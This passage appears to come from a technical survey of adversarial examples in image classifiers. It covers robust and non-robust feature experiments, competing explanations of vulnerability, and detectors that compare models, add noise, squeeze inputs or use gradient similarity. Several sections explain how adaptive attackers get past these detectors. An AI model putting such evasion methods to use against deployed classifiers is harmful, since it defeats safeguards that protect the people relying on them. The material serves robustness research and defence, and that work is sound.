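2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random and alter it until the network's last hidden representation of it is close to that of x.
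3. Give the altered image the label of x.

Because the starting image is random, anything in it that the robust network ignores should carry no information about the label. They made a "non-robust" version in the same way, using an ordinary network in step 1. Its images still look mostly like the starting images, so their labels look wrong to people. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each version and tested them on the original test images:

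| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust version | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust version | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness, so the data play a part in adversarial vulnerability. But the network was still far less robust than an adversarially trained one, and the gap was larger in later tests. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 2.0% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the changed images still contain non-robust features.

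A second experiment tests more directly whether attacks change useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, perturbed the image within an L2 distance of 0.5 so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, every label in this training set looks wrong. When the wrong classes were random, a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, the figure was 87.9%.

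Visible clues may instead explain part of this result. An attack that pushes a picture towards "airplane" may also make it slightly bluer, and blue sky is a clue that a new network could learn from. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features of this kind account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which they gave every image the label of the class after its own in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". The network trained on these images gave 43.7% of test images their true label and 16.2% the shifted label, whereas a network that had learned from the visible animal would call a test cat a deer. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new network gave 5.8% of test images their true label and 65.5% the shifted one. Faint visible clues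 are a poor explanation for the first result, because they would have to outweigh the whole visible animal.

The theory also explains why an attack made for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also more easily fooled by attacks made for the original network.

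### Ten thousand weak coordinates

In the extreme case, an attack on fragile patterns leaves nothing to detect. The example below is adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018).

Suppose an input consists of 10,000 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with mean 0.02y and variance 1, where y is the label, either 1 or -1. Each number's sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But their sum divided by 100 has mean 2y and variance 1, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

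An attacker now shifts every coordinate by 0.04 against the label, which is a twenty-fifth of its standard deviation. Each coordinate then has mean −0.02y, S has mean −2y, and its sign is right only 2.3% of the time. The average of y · S falls from 2 to −2, so S is a useful, non-robust feature. (Scaling S to variance 1 over both classes would shrink both values but not change their signs.)

An attacked input with label +1 now has exactly the same distribution as a clean input with label −1, and vice versa. If the two labels are equally common and the attacker treats them alike, attacked inputs have the same overall distribution as clean ones. Any detector that uses only these coordinates therefore rejects the same share of attacked and clean inputs, and its AUROC is 0.5. More computation or a perfect model of natural data would not help, and neither would a network's hidden representations,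 which depend only on the same coordinates.

Even a test on a batch of inputs, however large, would find no difference from the training data, because only the pairing of inputs with true labels differs, and a detector does not see the true labels. So the argument by Grosse and colleagues that adversarial inputs must differ from training data as a group fails here.

However, the attack has to be the right size to avoid detection. If the attacker shifts each coordinate by 0.08, S has mean −6y, and a detector that rejects inputs with S above 4 or below −4 catches 97.7% of attacks while rejecting 2.3% of clean inputs. If the shift is 0.02, S has mean 0, and rejecting inputs with S between −1 and 1 catches 68% of attacks and rejects 16% of clean inputs. A detector can look good against a fixed attack that shifts inputs too far or not far enough, but fail completely once the attacker adjusts the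 size.

The attacker also has to attack both classes. If all attacks make +1 inputs look like −1, a detector can catch 97.7% of the attacks by rejecting everything that looks like −1, but it then rejects half of all clean inputs. Among inputs that look like −1, it cannot distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related case with two normal distributions. The vulnerability there comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The average of the 10,000 coordinates has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 0.01, so a shift of 0.04 is small by the attacker's measure but is four standard deviations of this average. In their analysis, adversarial training makes the classifier act as if such low-variance directions varied more than they do, so it relies on them less.

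### A reference the attacker cannot alter

Suppose each input also includes a number r that the attacker cannot alter. It is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, independently of how the other coordinates vary around their means. A detector can then reject any input for which r and the sign of S disagree.

On clean inputs, they disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.023 + 0.05 × 0.977, or about 7%. Under attack, S is wrong 97.7% of the time, so the probability of disagreement is 0.95 × 0.977 + 0.05 × 0.023, or about 93%. The detector therefore catches about 93% of attacks and rejects about 7% of clean inputs.

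| System | Clean inputs labelled correctly | Clean inputs rejected | Attacked inputs labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of S alone | 97.7% | – | 97.7% |
| r alone | 95.0% | – | 5.0% |
| Best combination of S and r for clean inputs | 99.2% | – | 90.2% |
| Reject if S and r disagree | 92.8% | 7.0% | 4.9% |

The detector adds little to the protection r already provides. It lets through wrong answers on 4.9% of attacked inputs, compared with 5.0% for r alone, and it answers fewer clean inputs correctly. If it returned r's label instead of rejecting, it would be the same classifier as r. The advantages of rejecting are that it can alert an operator and that about 99.9% of the answers the detector accepts on clean inputs are correct.

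An attacker who can see r can evade detection more often by choosing inputs that r already gets wrong. Pushing S to the wrong side then makes the two agree, and 97.7% of attacks on such inputs go undetected. When attacks are rare, most of the detector's alarms would also be false. With 100 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs, it would raise about 93 true alarms and 70,000 false ones.

The table's third row shows why training for clean accuracy gives up most of the protection that r offers. On the 5% of clean inputs where r is wrong, a classifier can be right only by following the weak coordinates instead. Under attack, following them over r is usually a mistake, because r is right and the weak coordinates point the wrong way about 93% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error rate of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most 0.95/0.05 × δ, or 19δ. A classifier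 with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with 99% clean accuracy would have at most 19% robust accuracy with detection against shifts twice as large (0.08). The detector in the table avoids this limit only because its clean accuracy is lower, at 92.8%. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) shows that the trade-off becomes milder if the attacker cannot alter some of the features, even if these are fairly few.

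The example suggests, but does not prove for images, that if an attacker can fully imitate another class's fragile patterns, a detector needs a reference beyond those patterns, such as an adversarially trained model or a person who looks at the picture. The detector cannot be much better than that reference. Real attacks may imitate the patterns imperfectly, and a detector could then look for the errors, but an adaptive attacker has a reason to correct them.

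### Detectors that compare two kinds of evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision*, built a detector of this kind. Their network has two parts that each compute a hidden representation, one meant to hold robust features and the other non-robust ones. A shared classifier can make a prediction from either representation alone or from both together. To separate the two, training works as follows:

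1. Perturb a picture of a cat until the combined prediction changes, say to "dog".
2. Train the robust part to answer "cat" on the perturbed picture.
3. Train the non-robust part to answer "dog" on the same picture.
4. Train all three predictions to answer "cat" on the clean picture.

The detector rejects an input if the robust and non-robust predictions differ. On an equal mixture of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would be right half the time, this rule was right 64.8% of the time, or 68.8% with extra training to sharpen the separation.

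Wang and colleagues do not split these scores into false positives and false negatives, but their other results put limits on both. The better version's two predictions were right on about 88% and 94% of clean images, so they must have disagreed on 5% to 18% of them. To reach 68.8% overall, the rule must have caught 43% to 56% of the adversarial images.

Some of the misses were harmless. The classifier's accuracy on the mixture implies that about 40% of the attacked images still got the right label, but accepting them counted against the detector. One comparison score also does not fit the test as described. A method based on the altered datasets of Ilyas and colleagues scored only 4.9%, but its two predictions were both right on at least 61.8% of clean images, which alone should have given it about 31% on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images.

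The attacks in this test tried to change the combined prediction, but did not try to make the two separate predictions agree. An adaptive attacker would also try to change the robust prediction. In a separate test with an L∞ budget of 8/255, attacks on the robust prediction alone reduced its accuracy to 39.9% or lower, so it could not serve as a fixed reference.

Joe, Hwang and Shin (2019), in *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection*, trained a separate autoencoder for each label, with one hidden space for robust features and another for "vulnerable" ones. The system picks the label whose robust space fits the input best, then rejects the input if it fits that label's vulnerable space much better than clean images do. Training included adaptive attacks that repeatedly searched for images that would get past this check, and the autoencoders learned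 to move those images into the vulnerable space.

In static tests on MNIST and five classes of clothing pictures, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.99. One adaptive attack succeeded on about 30% of MNIST digits and 19% of clothing pictures, but it made large changes to the images. On MNIST, the average L2 distance was equivalent to about 5.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, compared with the 3.81 Carlini and Wagner needed to evade the density score.

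These success rates probably understate the danger. Joe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fitted the robust space better, and the vulnerable space less well, than the average clean image. A working detector has to accept most clean images, including many that don't meet both conditions, so its threshold would let more attacks through.

Joe and colleagues also argue that attacks cannot get past the detector without changing what the picture shows. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, lines appeared or disappeared in digits, and sneakers turned into sandals. If the true class changed, the new label was not an error under the error-region definition. But Joe and colleagues judged the changes by inspecting examples and did not ask independent people to label the images.

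In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) also separate robust from non-robust features. They report that another component of their model distinguishes clean images from adversarial ones almost perfectly. This component is trained on both kinds of image, so it is more like the detector of Metzen and colleagues than a comparison of two predictions.

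A second model can serve as a reference without being robust. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) checks whether two models' outputs are consistent, and reports an AUROC above 0.85 for every pair of models when an attacker targets either one. Detection improved as the attacks became stronger, because the outputs became less consistent. This result does not extend to an attacker who targets both models and tries to keep their outputs consistent.

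### Disagreement on clean images

A disagreement detector also rejects clean images whenever its reference and its classifier differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, provide the numbers for ImageNet, although they were not testing a detector. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on all 50,000 validation images. For one common design, ResNet-50, the results were:

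| L2 budget in adversarial training | Only the ordinary network right | Only the robust network right | Clean images a disagreement detector would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 4.6% | 12.2% to 31.5% |
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 4.3% | 14.3% to 33.9% |
| 3.0 | 16.9% | 3.6% | 20.5% to 40.8% |

The last column is calculated from their counts. The two networks must disagree when exactly one is right, and they may also disagree when both are wrong. The minimum false-positive rate rises with the training budget because the robust reference network misclassifies more clean images when it is trained to withstand larger attacks.

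Some of these alarms would prevent wrong answers. On about 4% of images, the ordinary network is wrong and the robust one is right. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to "natural jammers", fragile patterns in unaltered images that mislead the ordinary network. When they removed fine detail from these images, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. In the 10,000-coordinate example, the corresponding errors occur on the 2.3% of clean inputs for which S has the wrong sign.

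Cropping 2% from the edges of the images eliminated about a third of these errors, but new errors on other images kept the total almost the same. An operator therefore cannot remove these alarms with a fixed list of difficult images. Some of the disagreement may be unrelated to fragile patterns, since any two separately trained networks make somewhat different mistakes.

### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

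In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In one contribution, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that do not seem to use real patterns in the data at all. An ordinary targeted attack on a network f lowers the loss L(f, x, t) for the target class t. Nakkiran's attack also takes ten other networks fᵢ, trained on the same task, and lowers their average loss for the true class y:

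L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

This favours perturbations that fool f but not the others. A perturbation that adds a real pattern of the target class should affect all the networks, so the second term works against it. Nakkiran then tested the attacks on a newly trained network, and used perturbed images labelled with their target class to train another network, as Ilyas and colleagues had done:

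| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the original network | Also fools a new network | Clean accuracy after training on the attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new attack fooled the original network almost every time, but its images rarely fooled other networks. A network trained on those images learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels, so it scored below chance on the true labels. The original network's errors can therefore reflect real patterns in the data or not, depending on the attack method.

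Nakkiran also built a task that should contain no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. But after a network had trained on 10,000 images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its answer on almost all test images. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which indicates that the vulnerability came from overfitting.

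Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. A footnote in their paper makes the same point and cites Nakkiran's examples. They claim that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in models would not remove the problem. They also see Nakkiran's results as further evidence that transfer is linked to useful features, because a new network trained on the attacks that did not transfer learned nothing useful.

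This mostly settles which kinds exist, but not how common each one is. Crawford and colleagues measured this by comparing how four other networks, identical except for their random starting points, respond to the clean and attacked versions of an image. They divided the change in the networks' average output by the typical difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network, and a value near 1 indicates that the attack changed patterns all the networks use.

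On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful attacks with small perturbations were bugs, while larger perturbations mostly changed shared patterns. The two kinds also responded differently to random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. After these changes, 95.1% of the ordinary attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255 kept their target label. Among the attacks made not to transfer, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

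So a detector can look much better against bugs than against attacks on fragile features. A detector that rejects an image when a second ordinary network labels it differently would catch about 99% of Nakkiran's L∞ attacks, but would miss at least the 52.1% of ordinary L∞ attacks that transfer to the same target class. An attacker who knows about the second network can also reverse Nakkiran's method by lowering both networks' loss for the target class.

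If a robust reference still labels the input correctly, it will disagree with the fooled ordinary network whether the attack used a fragile pattern or a bug. A detector built on the fourth definition can therefore catch attacks that the definition excludes, but an alarm does not show which kind of attack it caught.

### Disputes over what counts as a feature

The formal definition also includes unintended cases. Goh (2019, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*) looked for non-robust features in simple linear models that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. For a linear feature, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to ε. None of the basic directions Goh examined was clearly both useful and non-robust, but Goh found two ways to build features that were.

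A useful, non-robust feature can be made by adding up many weak, non-robust features, as in the 10,000-coordinate example, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. To illustrate the second method, suppose r matches the label y 95% of the time, so that the average of y · r is 0.90, and u is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mixture (r + 100u)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.64. An attacker who can move both r and u by 0.04 can reduce that to (0.90 − 0.04 − 4)/√2, or about −2.2. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its useful information comes from r.

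Engstrom and colleagues agree that their definition allows this but reply that their experiments rule it out as an explanation. An attack on such a mixture would reverse only the noise. In the version of the experiment where every cat is labelled "deer", a new network would then learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the original test images, but the networks did not fail in this way. Both sides regard a more precise definition as an open problem.

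Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one with the same values on natural data. For example, one could reverse a robust feature's sign on every input that never occurs in natural data. If a small perturbation can reach such an input, the new feature is useful and non-robust, although it adds no information about natural data. The definition therefore depends on which functions are allowed as features. The experiments are less affected by this problem because they concern patterns that networks actually learn.

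Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether these patterns are useful in a broader sense. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled images. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from images without labels:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image;
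- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from an image.

Li and colleagues trained networks with each of the four methods on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting hidden representations. For each method, they divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images, and they took the lowest of the four ratios as the score. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. In the original supervised experiment, the two had given similar accuracies, 85.4% and 87.7%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

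Li and colleagues also found weaknesses in the robust version of the data. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, an ordinary network trained on a robust version had 18.93% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%. But networks trained on another robust version did much worse in tests with an L∞ budget of 4/255, with 3.52% for supervised training and 0.23% for contrastive learning. They take this as evidence that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

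The finding about usefulness narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it. Li and colleagues require a feature to be useful for several kinds of learning, while the original definition requires only that it help predict the label on clean images. A pattern that contrastive learning doesn't pick up can still meet the original definition, and an attacker can still use it against a supervised classifier.

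Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design, although they transferred well between different designs trained with labels. This result matters more for detection because it suggests that a network trained by another method might be a better reference than a second supervised one, at least against attackers who do not know about it. Li and colleagues did not test such a detector, and they found that the other methods produce their own fragile features, which an adaptive attacker could target along with those of the supervised network.

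## Inputs that exploit weaknesses of the learned function

Nakkiran's attacks fooled one network and almost no others, so they cannot depend on patterns that every network learns from the same data. Under the fifth definition, an input is adversarial for a network f if f gets it wrong because of a weakness in its learned function that another function could avoid while fitting the training data equally well. The same picture can be adversarial for one network and harmless to another, so a detector built on this definition has to examine how the network behaves around the input.

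Researchers disagree about what the weakness is. The main candidates are near-linearity, the position of the boundary between labels, and overlap between features inside the network. These explanations are compatible, and a single attack could exploit all three.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Suppose a network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by

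ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which grows with the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255, each value adds only 0.0003, but the score rises by 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically changes it by about 0.017, because most of the small changes cancel out.

The arithmetic is like that of the 10,000 weak coordinates. Each of those coordinates carried a little information about the label, but the weights here may be accidents of training that carry none.

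For a linear function, the one-step gradient attack is the best possible L∞ attack, so its success is some evidence for the linearity account. But PGD's many smaller steps usually do better, which means real networks are not linear across the whole perturbation budget. Linearity also doesn't explain which directions the network is sensitive to, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

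### Boundaries close to the data

The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which a classifier's top two labels have equal scores. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that the boundary curves little near the data, so the shortest path across it is nearly perpendicular to it. This describes the attack but does not explain why the boundary is so close to the data.

In the dimpled-manifold model, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021 to explain adversarial examples, the decision boundary moves early in training until it nearly coincides with the data manifold. Training then pushes the boundary slightly to one side of the manifold around images of one class and to the other side around images of another, which leaves shallow dimples. The training images end up on the correct side, but a short step off the manifold crosses the boundary.

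For example, suppose each input has a position u along the manifold and a height v above it, and all natural images have v = 0. The network calls an input a cat if

g(u) + 50v

is positive and a dog if it is negative, where g is 1 at the positions of cats and −1 at those of dogs. Every natural image gets the right label. But the boundary runs only 0.02 below the cats and 0.02 above the dogs, so an attacker who lowers a cat to v = −0.04 changes its score from 1 to −1. Training has no reason to reduce the factor of 50, because no training image has any height.

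The model fits the finding by Stutz et al. that ordinary attacks leave the manifold almost at a right angle. It does not cover the errors that Stutz et al. and Gilmer et al. found on the manifold.

### Features that overlap

The third account comes from interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally. Researchers in this field often treat a hidden representation h as a sum of features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as fur, that the network represents as a direction v, and its activation a is how strongly the property is present:

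h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

If there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this arrangement, superposition, in small networks. It works because few features are active on any one natural input. To read off feature j, the network measures h along vⱼ and gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

A feature's reading includes the summed interference from other features. Networks can learn to suppress small readings so that ordinary interference has no effect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that an attacker can overcome this suppression by coordinating many features at once.

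Suppose 80 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the network ignores readings of the target below 0.3. A natural image might have five of the 80 fully active, each with an activation of 1. Their interference is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the target stays off. An attacker takes an image in which none of the 80 is active and raises each by 0.25. Each adds only 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 to the target's reading, but together they add 1.0, well above the threshold. The network then treats the target feature as present, although nothing in the image shows it.

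Raising the target feature itself by 0.25 would not have been enough. The attacker could have used just 25 of the 80 features, which together add 0.3125. The falsely active target can also interfere with features in the next layer, so errors can build up through the network.

### Tests of the superposition account

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition, but could test only one direction in a real image classifier:

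| Network | Does changing superposition change robustness? | Does changing robustness change superposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | Not tested | Yes, by an indirect measure |

The toy models compress 100 features into 20 numbers and try to rebuild them. A model packs in more features when each one is rarer in the data. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models at different levels of feature rarity and attacked them with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

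Gorton and Lewis then adversarially trained the same kinds of model, which reduced superposition. Many of these models were more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so robustness depends on more than the amount of superposition. They suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

Nobody can directly set or measure the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the hidden representations of versions adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a representation from a few learned features at a time, which should be harder when many features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the representations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but representations that vary in fewer directions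 would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not their features overlap less.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition by forcing the information about k classes through m numbers. In their artificial task, each class has its own inputs, and the true label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. They could therefore recompute the true label after an attack, and they counted the attack as successful only if that label had not changed. When m equalled k, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With m = 2, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes and 11.1% for eight.

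They also derived the best perturbation for moving an input from one class to another and found that PGD's perturbations pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD follows by design whether or not any features overlap.

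The account also suggests why some attacks transfer between models and others do not. Separately trained models arranged their features differently when the data did not determine the arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led all the models to nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

The results for image classifiers are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues put a bottleneck before the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured how attacks changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With a bottleneck of two numbers, the overlap between classes predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, one for each class, the correlation was 0.16.

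But the wider bottleneck made the classifier hardly any more robust. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, its accuracy under attack was 13.8% with ten numbers and 11.5% with two, although its clean accuracy was 89.1% with ten and only 57.6% with two. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that low capacity is not the cause of the vulnerability. The figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer is not the main cause in these classifiers, though features may still overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

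### Clean inputs are fragile too

On all of these accounts, the weakness exists before any attack. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used PGD at 8/255 to cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%. At least 97% of the images it originally classified correctly therefore had a misclassified image within the budget. A detector that rejected every input with a differently classified image nearby would reject nearly all clean images. This is also why the Lipschitz-margin detector had so many false alarms at larger budgets.

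Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Unusual closeness to the boundary therefore did not distinguish the attacked images.

In the cat-and-dog example, a cat lowered to v = −0.04 has a score of −1 and lies 0.02 from the boundary. A clean dog has the same score and distance, and the score changes at the same rate around both, so no test of how the score behaves nearby can tell them apart. Measuring the height v would distinguish them, but that tests for unnatural inputs, and harmless noise also changes an image's height.

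A detector therefore needs evidence that someone altered the input, and fragility alone is not enough. One possible source of evidence is the clean original, which must still be close to the altered input. Roth and colleagues found that the distance from an attacked image to its original was on average 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. The detector doesn't have the original, but the network's scores may change in a recognizable way as the input is moved toward it.

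### Adding noise

The detector that Roth and colleagues built looks for this by adding random noise:

1. Classify the input x, and call the resulting label y.
2. For every other class z, compute the gap between the two scores, f_z(x) − f_y(x). This is negative, because y has the highest score.
3. Add random noise to x many times and average how much each gap changes.
4. Subtract the average change for clean images with the same pair of classes, and divide by its standard deviation.
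5. Reject x if the result for any z exceeds a threshold set for that pair.

Suppose an attacked picture of a cat scores 10 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", so the cat score minus the dog score is −3. With noise added, the average scores are 8.5 and 8, and the gap rises by 2.5 to −0.5. If the same gap rises by 0.4 on average for clean pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the standardized change is (2.5 − 0.4)/0.6 = 3.5. That is high enough to be suspicious, even though the network still classifies the noisy picture as "dog". Because the score for "cat" rose relative to the score for "dog", the detector can also guess that the original class was "cat".

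This test would find nothing if the function were exactly linear, because noise that is as likely to raise a pixel value as to lower it leaves the average of a weighted sum unchanged, whether the image is clean or attacked. The test's success in static tests therefore means that the scores curve around attacked images, which the linearity account leaves out. Roth and colleagues describe an attacked image as sitting in a narrow cone surrounded by the original class.

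They also ran an adaptive test, in which PGD averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would survive the noise:

| CIFAR-10 network | Static test: clean images rejected | Static test: attacks caught | Adaptive test: clean images rejected | Adaptive test: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
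| Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

In their introduction, Roth and colleagues nevertheless state that even an attacker who knows about the detector cannot evade it. That claim was already too strong, since more than a quarter of adaptive attacks got past the detector on the best network. Among later re-tests, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reports bypassing the detector, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that it rests on the common misconception that oddities of the examples made by standard attacks can reveal all adversarial examples.

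### Simplifying the image

*Feature Squeezing* uses a simpler version of the image instead of noise. If the classifier's answer depends on fine adjustments to the pixels, removing fine detail should change that answer. The paper uses two main kinds of "squeezer". One reduces the number of colour levels, and the other smooths the image by replacing pixel values with averages or medians of similar or neighbouring ones.

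Reducing colour depth to one bit turns every grey value below 0.5 into 0 and every other value into 1. A perturbation of 0.3 then has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8, and most pixels in an MNIST image fall in those ranges. Smoothing works better against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount.

If p(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities, the suspicion score is

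max over squeezers s of ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For two classes with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) before squeezing and (0.2, 0.8) after it, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2. The designers chose thresholds that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration exceeded:

| Data | Threshold | Clean images rejected | Successful static attacks caught |
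|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 4.0% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 4.9% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.3% | 85.9% |

The thresholds show how fragile the network is around clean photographs. Simplifying a clean digit hardly ever changes the output, but for about one in 20 clean CIFAR-10 images, a little smoothing or colour reduction moves more than half of the total probability to other classes. The detector's threshold has to allow changes of that size, so it misses attacks that cause smaller ones.

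On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every attack made with Carlini and Wagner's L2 method but only 21% of successful one-step gradient attacks and 55% of successful attacks from an iterated version. The designers suspect this is because the gradient attacks make larger changes, which survive the squeezing, so the classifier gives the same wrong answer for the original and squeezed inputs.

An attacker can exploit this with a somewhat larger perturbation. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks readily got past the combined detector with minimal visible distortion. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had already found the combined detector ineffective against an adaptive attacker.

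*Feature Squeezing* disputed how much this mattered for MNIST. It tested the attack by He and colleagues on its own network with a much lower threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of digits with no limit on the changes, but on at most 1% with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The paper did not test the attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where the thresholds are hundreds of times higher.

### Comparing the input with trusted examples

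Noise and squeezing change the input and keep the network fixed. A detector can also keep the input fixed and ask how the network's answer depends on its parameters. The influence of a training example x* on an input x′ is an estimate of how the loss on x′ would change if x* had counted slightly more in training:

I(x*, x′) = −∇L(x′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x*).

The gradients are with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The network's prediction for a clean picture of a cat should depend on the training pictures of cats in the usual way, while its prediction for an attacked picture may not.

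H is enormous for a real network, so Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, leave it out and use ∇L(x′)ᵀ · ∇L(x*). This number is positive if a training step that lowers the loss on x* also lowers the loss on x′. They report an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in static tests. In adaptive tests on MNIST, the attacks either needed large distortions or remained detectable, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96. Many detectors have looked better on MNIST than on other data, so these results are only weak evidence that the method would work elsewhere.

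Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, developed the idea into a detector that needs neither the training data nor H. It requires only the network and a set of trusted inputs:

1. Start from the trained parameters and take about 2,000 small, noisy training steps, with a pull that keeps the parameters near their starting point.
2. At each step, record the loss on every trusted input and on the test input. The label for each is the network's own original answer.
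3. Compute the correlation between the test input's record and each trusted input's record.
4. Reject the test input if its correlations with the trusted inputs are too low.

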